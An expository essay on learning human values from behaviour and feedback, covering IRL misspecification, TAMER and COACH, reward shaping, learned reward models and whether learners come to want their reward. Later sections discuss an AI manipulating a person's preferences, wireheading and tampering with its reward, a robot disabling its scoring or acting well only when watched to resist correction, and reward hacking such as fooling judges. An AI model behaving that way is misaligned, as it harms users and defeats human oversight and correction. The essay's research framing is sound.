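This is a real improvement, but Martin's behaviour did not show that his discounting is a mistake. The researchers made that judgement when they put the discounting in the planner. They could have put it in the reward function instead, and said that he wants different things at noon and at night. Most people would probably side with what Martin wants at noon, but they might not do the same for a miser who resolves at noon every day to eat alone, then gives in every evening and has a lovely dinner with friends.

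### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much error IRL can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the three most widely used models. In the simplest, people always choose the best action. In the *Boltzmann* model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after it if they choose optimally from then on, and β is how reliably they choose better actions. If one action has Q = 2 and the other has Q = 1, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. In the *maximal causal entropy* model, people trade off reward against keeping their behaviour varied.

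Skalse and Abate asked whether an IRL program with unlimited data from someone who does not fit its model would still be guaranteed to infer a reward function that leads to the right behaviour. With the model of perfect choice, any mistake by the person removes the guarantee. With the Boltzmann model, the guarantee holds as long as, in every situation, the person sometimes takes each possible action and takes the best one most often. The person can therefore make many mistakes when a choice is hard and few when it is easy. Martin does not meet this condition, because on Friday nights he usually does what is worse by his own standards.

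Even this tolerance applies only to finding the best course of action. To rank all the others correctly as well, the Boltzmann model must be accurate in everything except β, and the entropy model must be accurate in everything except the weight it gives to variety.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, γ, or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. Suppose a machine infers from someone's choices that a cake tomorrow is worth 0.75 biscuits today. If the person's γ is 0.5, a cake is worth 1.5 biscuits to them. If the machine assumes a γ of 0.9, it will value the cake at only 0.83 biscuits and bring the biscuit when it can offer either immediately. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, since researchers usually choose γ rather arbitrarily.

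These guarantees require the best behaviour to come out exactly right, so they leave open whether a nearly correct model might be good enough. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. This is a serious problem for inferring values from behaviour alone, although it does not show that large errors are typical in practice.

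### Help from the person

In ordinary IRL, the person acts as if nobody were watching. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues turned the problem into a game for a person and a robot in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both players are scored by the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to ask. The paper proves that acting as one would alone is no longer the best the person can do. Someone making tea alone would just take the right tin, but someone teaching a robot might first open the red tin, show the robot the paprika and put the tin back. This takes a few seconds and could save the robot from a bad mistake.

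Teaching resolves a lot of ordinary ambiguity, but the robot still needs an assumption about how a person's lessons relate to what that person wants. The best solutions to the game rely on the person teaching well. The mirror-image Martin would teach the opposite of what he wants, so his lessons would look the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgments often agree. Their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Perhaps a machine could have the same assumptions. One candidate is the infants' expectation that others act efficiently, though it may not be inborn, since infants have already seen a lot of behaviour by six months. It is also too crude to show what Martin wants, because he doesn't act efficiently.

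Language models may get around part of this difficulty. Novels, diaries and advice columns describe many people who do the opposite of what they want, and include other people's opinions about why. A model trained on such text can easily infer that Martin would rather have gone swimming, without being given a formal definition of a mistake. This is consistent with the theorem, because the human judgements in the text supply the normative assumptions. Even so, the practical problem looks much less hopeless than it did in 2017. Developers still have to decide whose judgements to trust when people disagree.

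### Wants that move

All these methods assume there is a settled reward function to find. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people's preferences are layered, change over time and partly take shape while someone is asking about them. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though the two figures contain the same information. After a difficult choice, they often come to like the option they picked more and the one they rejected less. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to consider how an AI system changes people's preferences as well as how well it satisfies them.

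Their evidence is stronger for tastes and plans than for deeper values, which they describe as relatively persistent. But the warning about influence also follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis. Suppose a machine would score 10 by serving Martin's present wants, but could instead make him crave something very easy to supply. It would then score 100 if the craving reflected what he really wants, to which it assigns only a 1% probability, and 9.5 otherwise, because the craving does him little harm. The expected score is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the machine does better by changing Martin than by serving his present wants, even though it assigns a 99% probability to the new want not really being his.

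### The hunter at the waterhole

A hunter who hides beside a waterhole has solved a problem much like Russell's by inferring from tracks and habits that antelope will cross open ground when they are thirsty enough. The hunter uses their thirst to plan, but does not come to want them to drink. A more accurate inference would only make the hunter more dangerous. Byrnes makes the same point in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* about soldiers, who try to read the minds of people they are about to kill.

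Engineers can try to close this gap between knowing and caring by giving the machine the inferred reward function as its own. The cooperative game closes it by definition, since the robot's score is the person's reward. A trained robot is a harder case because it could still learn the wrong aim, like the tea robot with its red tin.

Young children often seem to adopt an aim as soon as they recognise it, like the infants who pulled apart the dumbbell after seeing an adult try and fail. Byrnes thinks that people adopt each other's aims and norms largely because of innate social drives, and that understanding other minds does not create those drives. Clever sociopaths, for example, can pass tests of what other people believe, but he writes that when psychologists try to teach them to care about others, they just get better at faking it.

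## Is giving a model feedback like training an animal?

Someone who only watches Martin has to guess which of his choices are mistakes. A teacher can instead give a learner *evaluative feedback*, which is praise, blame or scores for what the learner did. Animal trainers get remarkable results with little else, and developers use it to train language models. These two kinds of training, which people often describe as the same activity, are more alike in how the learner responds to feedback than in what the teacher means by it. Many learning programs act to get more praise, much as a hungry dog acts to get food, but the people who give the praise mostly seem to mean it as a message.

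### Five minutes with a dog

Reward can only strengthen something the animal has already done, so Thorndike had to wait for a cat to catch the loop by accident. With a more complicated task, that might never have happened. *Shaping* addresses this problem by rewarding intermediate steps. In *How to Teach Animals*, Skinner (1951) explained how to do it at home with a dog, some food and a "cricket", a toy that makes a sharp click.

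The trainer first clicks and tosses a scrap of food, repeatedly, until the dog goes for the food as soon as it hears the click. The click then works as a reward itself, and it is faster than food. Skinner thought that a delay of even one second destroyed much of a reward's effect. To teach the dog to touch a cupboard handle, the trainer clicks when the dog moves at all, then only when it turns towards the cupboard, then only when it goes nearer, and finally only when its nose approaches the handle. The trainer must not touch, coax or talk to the dog. Skinner said that even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes.

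*Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* credits this article with the first use of the word "shaping" and describes how zoos now use shaping to take blood samples from chimpanzees and grizzly bears. Skinner was confident that a trainer who controlled all the relevant conditions could completely determine an animal's behaviour. The Brelands' raccoon, which would not let go of its coins, is a good reason to doubt this.

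Skinner also described how to make a pigeon appear to read. The trainer feeds the bird when it pecks a card printed with PECK, and turns off the light for a while when it pecks one printed with DON'T PECK. The pigeon soon obeys both cards, but it has only learned to tell two patterns apart. Counting correct pecks would not show the trainer how little the bird understood.

People shape each other too, often without meaning to. In Skinner's example, a busy mother ignores her child's quiet requests and answers the loud ones, so the child gets louder. She gets used to the new volume and then answers only requests that are louder still. She wants a quieter child, but her attention rewards shouting, and Skinner's kind of learner responds to what is rewarded regardless of what the teacher intends.

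### Two ways to take a compliment

In 2009 the computer scientists Brad Knox and Peter Stone designed a way for a person to train a program by pressing buttons for good and bad while it acts. They called it TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A simple approach would have been to treat each press as reward and let an ordinary RL program maximise the total. TAMER instead learns to predict what the trainer will press. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) gives the error it learns from as

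error = H − Ĥ(s, a)

where H is the feedback the trainer gave and Ĥ(s, a) is the feedback the program predicted for action a in situation s. If the program predicted 0.4 and the trainer pressed +1, the error is 0.6, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the prediction rises to 0.7. In each situation, the program takes the action with the highest prediction.

The original TAMER ignores all later feedback, which *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as setting the discount factor γ to 0. This is usually less short-sighted than it sounds because, as *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) points out, a person who judges an action already has some idea of its long-term effects. Somebody who praises the tea robot for filling the kettle does so because tea will follow. If the robot then added up all the praise it expected later, it would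 count the value of the tea twice.

TAMER assumes that an action in a given situation deserves the same feedback whatever the learner usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing the green ones. Each dog made three trips. On the first two, some dogs walked straight across the green, some took a detour around it, and some took the best route. On the third trip, every dog took the detour.

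The trainers saw the same first step on that last trip, but rated it differently depending on what the dog had done before. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave it an average of 9.8 if the dog had been crossing the green, which made the step an improvement; −18.3 if it had been taking the detour all along, which made the step a failure to improve; and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route, which made the step a lapse.

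MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed a learning program called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is Q − V, where Q is the total reward from taking action a now and then carrying on as usual, and V is the total reward from just carrying on as usual. Suppose three actions lead to total rewards of 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves criticism. COACH makes an action more likely after praise, makes it less likely after criticism, and changes nothing when there is no feedback.

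When Skinner's dog gets food, the food is the reward, r, in the TD formula, and the dog's brain computes the prediction error. COACH instead uses the trainer's button press as the prediction error, so the trainer provides the signal that dopamine neurons provide in the dog.

The two programs performed differently on a small wheeled robot with a camera. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, such as following a pink ball or going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but tended to forget earlier lessons, and it failed to learn the two that the trainer had to build up from parts. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked, so this was more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

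MacGlashan and colleagues also found a case in which praise made TAMER stop doing the right thing. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then taught it to move forward near the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single reward. It then moved forward. The trainer meant the reward as approval, but it was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so it lowered the prediction for staying still. For example, if TAMER predicted 5 for staying and 3 for moving, a reward of 1 would be 4 less than predicted. With a learning rate of 0.75, the prediction for staying would fall to 5 − 3 = 2, below the prediction for moving.

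### The dog that never goes in

A woman wants her dog, Fido, to walk up the garden path and into the house. She gives him a biscuit for each step towards the house and nothing for a step back. If Fido takes the biscuits as a sign of where to go, he soon learns the way. But if he wants as many biscuits as possible, he can keep stepping forward and back, gaining a biscuit each time, because he would get no more once he went into the house.

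A bigger reward at the door fixes this only if it outweighs the rewards for pacing. Suppose Fido has reached the last tile and discounts later rewards by γ at each step. Pacing back and forth from there is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or γ/(1 − γ²), and the treat at the door has to be worth more than that. The threshold is about 4.7 biscuits with γ = 0.9 and about 50 with γ = 0.99, so the problem gets worse the more patient the dog is. With γ = 0, as in the original TAMER, pacing is worth nothing and any treat will bring him in.

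Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used such loops to find out what people mean by their rewards. A teacher who expects the learner to maximise reward should avoid rewarding round trips, while a teacher who uses rewards to say "right" and "wrong" has no reason to worry about such trips. The researchers recruited 741 people online over three sets of experiments and had them train virtual learners on a three-by-three grid. The correct route was four steps long, up twice and right twice, with flowerbeds to one side.

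In the first experiment, 39 people (after one exclusion) each saw 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible move. They rated each step on a slider scored from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between. The ratings for a six-step circuit, along the path and back to the start through the flowerbeds, added up to +1.20 on average. The researchers also asked how many praises would make up for a scolding or a shock, and used each person's answers to weigh that person's feedback. By this measure, 36 of the 39 gave net positive feedback for at least one loop.

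About two fifths of these people did roughly what the message theory predicts, rewarding correct steps and punishing wrong ones. A slightly larger group rewarded the dog just for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Neither theory had predicted this, and it makes the loop worse because the dog is rewarded for walking in either direction along the path.

People may think of praise as speech but of biscuits as a reward. To test this, the researchers gave 80 more people one of two feedback scales. One ran from a shock to a biscuit, with a tap and a rub in between, and the other had only scolding and praise. The choice of scale made almost no difference, as 36 of 40 people created a loop that earned net positive feedback with the first scale and 35 of 40 did with the second.

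A good animal trainer might start by rewarding every step and then phase those rewards out, so the second set of experiments gave people more time to do this. Each of 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog was programmed to improve no matter what they did. After two perfect days, it walked the six-step circuit and still earned 0.67 on average. For another 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the circuit, and it earned 0.19 on average, too little to distinguish from zero.

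That last result is the weakest part of the case because it suggests that people do gradually wean a learner off rewards. But they had not finished by the day of the circuit, when correct steps along the path still earned 0.43 on average, and the experiment tested only that one loop. The remaining praise doesn't quite fit COACH either. The advantage of the right step is zero once a learner always takes it, so the praise should have stopped after a perfect week.

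In the third set of experiments, the learners responded to what people did. There were three groups of 180 people, and each person trained one of six programs for ten game days. Four of the programs maximised reward. The other two used Bayes' rule to infer which behaviour the trainer was trying to teach, taking reward as evidence that a step was correct. People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only those training the Bayesian programs could reliably teach the whole task. The reward-maximising programs paced about collecting rewards and often never went into the house.

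Programs that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to train. People did not reduce the rewards that these programs were exploiting, and in one experiment they gave larger rewards to the programs that could plan ahead, which were among the best at exploiting them. Yet in simulations, a trainer who gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backward or onto flowerbeds succeeded with all six programs. Human trainers produced the same pattern when the learner was a cartoon four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without getting mud on the carpet, and they could only praise or scold him.

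These are strong results about how ordinary people give feedback to cartoons on a screen. Skinner would probably have noticed the pacing and changed his reward schedule. The experiments also don't show how real dogs and children respond to rewards, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Real rewards can't be arbitrary signals. Nobody would use a biscuit to mean "wrong" and a shock to mean "right", so the message seems to depend on the reward being pleasant.

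### After the praise stops

Some evidence about human learners points the same way. People who think a teacher knows their ability well can take praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because a teacher who expects more of them is harder to impress. Studies of motivation have also found that people become less interested in an activity when they see a reward as an attempt to control them, and more interested when they see praise as information about their competence. Both results suggest that the effect of feedback depends on more than how pleasant it is.

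*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't care for this style at first. After he graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing clearly because he now likes it. Skinner's dog, by contrast, would eventually give up a trick if the rewards stopped, which is how Skinner tells trainers to clear the way for a new one.

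For value alignment, we would much rather have a model like Allen. A language model may look like him, because it normally keeps its trained behaviour after people stop scoring it. But a model whose connections no longer change cannot unlearn anything, so this persistence is little evidence of whether it came to like short sentences for their own sake. A better test would be to resume training with a different reward and see how much of the behaviour survives.

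### Rewards that cancel out

Engineers who understand reward maximisation have, like dog owners, accidentally rewarded behaviour they didn't want. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to a goal. It learned to ride in circles around the goal, collecting reward on the parts of each lap that brought it nearer.

The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to reward progress without paying for circles. The designer gives every situation a *potential*, Φ, which says how promising it is, and adds this reward for each step:

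extra reward = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Let the four tiles of Fido's path have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let γ be 1. Each step forward earns 1, as before, but each step back now loses 1. Around any loop, each tile's potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero. A detour through the flowerbeds also cancels out if those tiles have potentials. If the owner adds a separate reward for going into the house, Fido gains nothing by going in later.

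With discounting, the extra rewards around a loop no longer add up to exactly zero. If γ is 0.9, the step from potential 2 to potential 3 earns 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and the step back earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. The second step is discounted by 0.9, so the round trip earns 0.7 − 1.08 = −0.38. But over an endless walk, the potentials of all later tiles cancel, and the discounted extra rewards add up to minus the potential of the starting tile, wherever the dog goes. Since this total is the same for every policy, it cannot make a worse policy look better than the best one.

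Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee requires a potential that stays fixed during training. Ordinary praise does not meet this condition. The dog trainers judged the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before, and many penalized walking back too lightly or even rewarded it.

Potential-based shaping also needs a correct reward to add to. It can help a learner reach the house sooner, but the goal of reaching the house comes from a separate reward for entering it. Nobody knows how to write that separate reward for a goal such as kindness.

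### Stuck at the top of the ladder

Developers can avoid writing the reward by *learning from human preferences*, as when people taste the tea robot's two cups and say which is better. The second model, which learns from their choices, is called a *reward model*. In the version that Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, people compare two short clips of a system's behaviour, and the reward model assumes that

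P(person prefers clip A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards within each clip. This is the Boltzmann model of human choice with β = 1, applied to clips. The developers adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit people's answers as well as possible.

The formula leaves out what happens after a clip ends. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Suppose the player scores no points in either clip, but one ends with the character at the top of the ladder and the other with it on the floor. Most people would prefer the first clip, because the character is nearly there. The reward model can fit this preference only by assigning reward to the top of the ladder.

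In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) suppose that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the situation in which it ends. They prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting points, with enough comparisons to link all the situations, the learned reward function equals the value function, apart from a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value. The tea robot would be rewarded for a full kettle, since people like to see one, and might never make the tea.

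Their main example has three states, which we can think of as a waiting area, a ladder and a prize. In the waiting area, the learner gets a reward of 0 per step and has a small chance, ε, of reaching the ladder if it tries. On the ladder, it gets a reward of −1 per step and can either stay or move on to the prize. The prize gives a reward of M, and the learner then returns to the waiting area.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. The wait then takes 100 steps on average, so a full cycle takes 102. The true reward per cycle is −1 + 20 = 19. Suppose the learned reward function, or proxy, gives the ladder +1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct.

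| What the learner does | Average reward per step by the proxy | True average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, climbs the ladder and takes the prize | 21/102 = 0.21 | 19/102 = 0.19 |
| Stays on the ladder for ever | 1 | −1 |

Staying on the ladder scores almost five times as high as the intended behaviour under the proxy, even though no policy is actually worse. The prize still scores 20 times as high as the ladder, so anyone who checked whether the proxy ranked the three states sensibly would probably be satisfied.

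A small confusion between reward and value is enough to produce that +1. The ladder is one step from the prize, so its value is about 18.6 higher than the waiting area's. A proxy made of nine parts reward and one part value would score the ladder at 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 1. Any score above about 0.2 would keep the learner on the ladder. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the share of value in the mixture, the proxy will lead to the worst possible behaviour if the prize is large enough and the chance at it is rare enough.

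This depends heavily on the prize being hard to repeat. If the learner could always get from the waiting area to the ladder in one step, a cycle would take three steps and earn 21/3 = 7 per step under the proxy, and the learner would do as intended. A means that the learner can enjoy indefinitely is dangerous when the goal is rarely reached or when reaching it ends the task, as when Fido goes into the house.

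The best evidence outside mathematics comes from a 2018 study of Atari games by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which programs trained on learned rewards got stuck in this way. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program stayed at the top of the ladder. In *Private Eye*, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, much as Fido paced outside the house. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask these patients to delay washing for a minute at first, and then for longer. If the reward model learned to score one-minute successes highly, the AI could get the most reward by repeating them forever, because a cured patient would leave.

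Marklund and colleagues say that their theorems cover only simple cases, and that real reward models are unlikely to be such neat mixtures. A different confusion, in which the learned reward is exactly each action's advantage relative to the best policy, would do less harm. The best action would always score 0 and any other action would score less, so no loop could add up to a positive reward. Knox and colleagues (2024) showed that such a reward preserves the best behaviour, but they found that a learner could do badly when the reward was only approximately right.

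Loops of this kind are also unlikely in the most familiar use of human preferences in language models. A person compares two complete answers and the episode ends, so the model has no chance to return to an earlier step. The risk should be larger for models that work on their own for thousands of steps and earn reward for appearing to make progress. It is a broader question how large models behave when they find a flaw in their reward, since many such flaws have nothing to do with means and ends.

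### Telling the learner why

When Alex's parents give him sweets for using the toilet, they expect him to conclude that using it is the right thing to do. They would be dismayed if he concluded that the toilet is a source of sweets. To draw the right conclusion, he has to think about why they gave him the sweets. His parents can also just tell him, through the kind of language channel Turing wanted for his child machine.

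Two developers have recently moved towards giving models more reasons for behaving as intended. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes a document the company uses in training its Claude models. The previous version was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) uses five values to reorganise the company's public account of how its models should behave. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, and says it is exploring ways to train models to understand why the principles matter.

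Feedback that includes reasons is closer to how people teach than a score is. A child told only "don't give the dog chocolate" may still offer him cocoa powder, while one who hears that chocolate makes dogs ill probably won't. In everyday life, people also mix praise with explanations and demonstrations, which the trainers in the dog experiments couldn't do.

But these documents describe what the companies hope to achieve and do not measure the effect of giving a model reasons. To measure that effect, someone would have to train two models on the same rules and examples, give the explanations to only one, and compare how the two behave in situations the rules do not cover.

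Two earlier results are related. Presenting insecure code as educational kept GPT-4o from turning malicious, and the extra text about well-behaved AI systems in *Alignment Pretraining* still made a difference after later training. Neither tests whether explaining a principle works better than just stating it, or whether the effect would survive long RL training that rewarded something else.

The comparison with Alex also has a gap, because parents can usually count on a child wanting their approval without having to instill that desire. The message-reading programs in the dog experiments acted on their best guess about what the trainer wanted because the researchers had built them to. Explanations can improve a model's guess, but the model could understand every reason in its constitution and still not care, as the hunter at the waterhole does not.

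## Does a learner come to want the reward it is trained on?

At McGill University in the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds put an electrode in a rat's brain, placed the rat in an open space and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept returning to the spot where Olds had last stimulated it, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student, then let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever.

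Rats in the experiment described in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) kept pressing a lever when the only reward was a brief pulse to the septal area. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the pulse reinforced pressing about as well as natural rewards do. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that later researchers got especially vigorous pressing by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres running through the base of the brain. A textbook from Macmillan reports that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. A teaching document from ENS Lyon, a French university, describes rats that pressed the lever instead of taking the time to eat, and compares them to people taking drugs.

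These rats were less out of control than the usual story suggests, though they have become a standard warning about what a learner might do if it could reach its own reward signal. If the current acted like a reward of 1, the value of pressing would rise to 1 and stop, because the prediction error would shrink to 0. If the current instead produced the same prediction error at every press, the value would keep rising, and even a moderate current would eventually have the rat pressing as fast as it could.

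Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues, in *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?*, let rats work for brain stimulation of different strengths. With moderate stimulation, the rats settled into working part of the time and did not speed up as they earned more. This held for 26 rats with electrodes and for nine in which light activated the dopamine neurons directly. Each burst of stimulation still released dopamine, although the researchers had measured dopamine and behaviour together in only two rats. Direct access to the reward system apparently need not produce an ever-growing compulsion.

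### Wanting without liking

The lever experiments do not show that the rats enjoyed the current. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced pleasure, and Kent Berridge at first agreed. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed his mind. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so a researcher can judge from their faces how much they like a taste. Berridge and his colleagues removed 98 to 99% of the dopamine from two regions of rats' brains. Those rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily, but they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine systems of other rats, those rats pursued and ate more food but showed no more sign of liking it.

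Berridge named the pull towards a reward *wanting* and the pleasure of getting it *liking*. In people too, one can occur without the other. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons delivered a placebo, and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Robinson and Berridge think repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of some vulnerable people more responsive to anything associated with the drug, so they want the drug more even if they like it less. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* adds that liking depends on small, fragile circuits while wanting depends on robust ones, which may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

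Not everyone separates wanting from liking so sharply. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that genes specify certain things as goals, and that the same specification makes an animal both work for them and feel something when it gets them. That would be an efficient way to build an animal. Wanting and liking normally go together, but the cocaine users worked for something they could not feel.

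A computer program's reward is a number that the training software uses to adjust the program. The cocaine study suggests that people can pursue a reward without enjoying it, so a program that feels no pleasure might still pursue its reward.

### Tea or the button

Suppose the tea robot gets a point whenever its owner presses a button to signal that the tea was good. The robot could conclude that good tea brings points or that button presses do, and both ideas fit everything it has seen. If it reaches the button and presses it without making tea, it still gets a point, which fits only the second idea.

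Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation could refute the idea that the sending of the reward is what matters. An advanced agent that accepted this idea would have an incentive to take control of its own reward, which AI researchers call *wireheading*. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that, under two assumptions, such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, are more hopeful, and analyse designs that would remove an agent's reason to tamper with its reward.

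In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) draws almost the opposite lesson from how reward works. When someone eats a slice of pizza, for example, the taste releases reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If none of those thoughts was about reward, the brain has no thought about reward to strengthen.

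Turner applies this to a robot that somebody trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever makes the robot notice rubbish and pick it up. Later, the robot works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again and less inclined to tidy, so a robot that cares about tidying has good reason not to press it.

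Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a learner that seeks reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot only ever tidied in a blue room, training would favour an attachment to blue walls as much as an attachment to reward. Selection also does not reliably create a desire for the thing being selected for. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but that did not become the main aim of most people.

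Turner has since narrowed the argument. Turner originally claimed in the essay that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it. That is not true of every RL method, so within months Turner revised the claim to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A later note limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions that the writer Gwern disputes Turner's conclusion for a broad range of RL algorithms. A program that plans by predicting each option's reward and picking the option with the highest does seem to aim at reward in a fairly literal sense.

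For the methods Turner discusses, whether a learner comes to want its reward depends a lot on whether the reward ever fails to match the task during training. If the owner of the rubbish robot never gives a point by mistake, tidying and seeking points produce the same actions, and training cannot favour one over the other. If the owner also gives points when the robot has merely pushed the rubbish under a rug, a robot that seeks points earns more of them than one that tidies, so training can favour seeking points.

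### The drug nobody takes

Many people avoid a drug because they know it would be intensely rewarding. Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, treats this as a case of goal misgeneralisation in humans. The brain's reward function would give the drug a high score, but people choose by their value function, which they learned without taking the drug.

Suppose a woman's present life brings a reward of 3 a day, and life on the drug would bring 10. She has seen what happened to a cousin who took it, and her value function estimates life on the drug at −5. She turns the drug down, so her brain never receives the reward that would have corrected the estimate.

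If capable learners always pursued the largest reward they knew of, a person who knew how rewarding a drug was would take it. Turner's account better explains why she might refuse, because a reward can change her only after she receives it. Turner notes that the theorems guaranteeing that an RL program will find the best policy don't apply to her, because they assume that the program keeps trying everything. Addiction also fits this account. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and someone who never tries it avoids that risk.

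She may also have the simpler reason that she expects withdrawal, debt and lost friends to outweigh the pleasure. In that case, she is still seeking reward, just over a longer period. A better test would be a harmless device that supplied the same bliss for life. Many people would probably refuse that too, but Turner concedes that reward matters to people to some extent. If people had to choose between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza, Turner thinks most would choose the pleasure unless they were really hungry.

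People sometimes go further and change the reward itself. Byrnes gives the examples of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict who takes naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. Both are in effect editing their reward function to agree with their value function, which is an excellent thing to do from their own point of view.

But a learner's ability to protect its own values is a problem for a designer who relies on reward to correct its goals. Suppose the tea robot has become attached to the red tin, and its designer plans to correct this by taking away points. To a robot that understands the plan, the new reward is like the drug, because it would make the robot want something it doesn't want now. The robot could avoid this by disabling the scoring system, or by leaving the tin alone whenever the designer is watching.

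Byrnes points out that the reward function can correct the value function only after the AI has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to escape with a copy of itself or to rewrite the reward function. Turner's argument does not remove this danger. His essay quotes Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, as saying that an AI with no interest in reward would probably still want control of the reward button, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

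### Keys, coins and a claw

Experiments with simple programs mostly support Turner. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes one that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. A program received a reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the program with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

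In another well-known case, a program that earned its reward by collecting a coin learned instead to run to the right. Both programs had learned to pursue something that used to go along with reward, rather than reward for its own sake or the aim their designers had in mind. Ngo and colleagues warn that better planning can make this worse, since a program that is better at getting keys will collect more useless keys.

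Reward hacking can look like a desire for reward. Ngo and colleagues describe a program that was trained to grab a ball with a claw, using the judgements of people watching through a camera. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which fooled the judges into thinking it had grasped the ball. The program could learn this without any model of the judges, by repeating a movement that had earned reward before. In a later reply, posted under the name TurnTrout, Turner argues that most reward hacking is of this kind. A model that writes the expected answers to a test directly into its code has found an unintended solution, which is different from seeking reward for its own sake.

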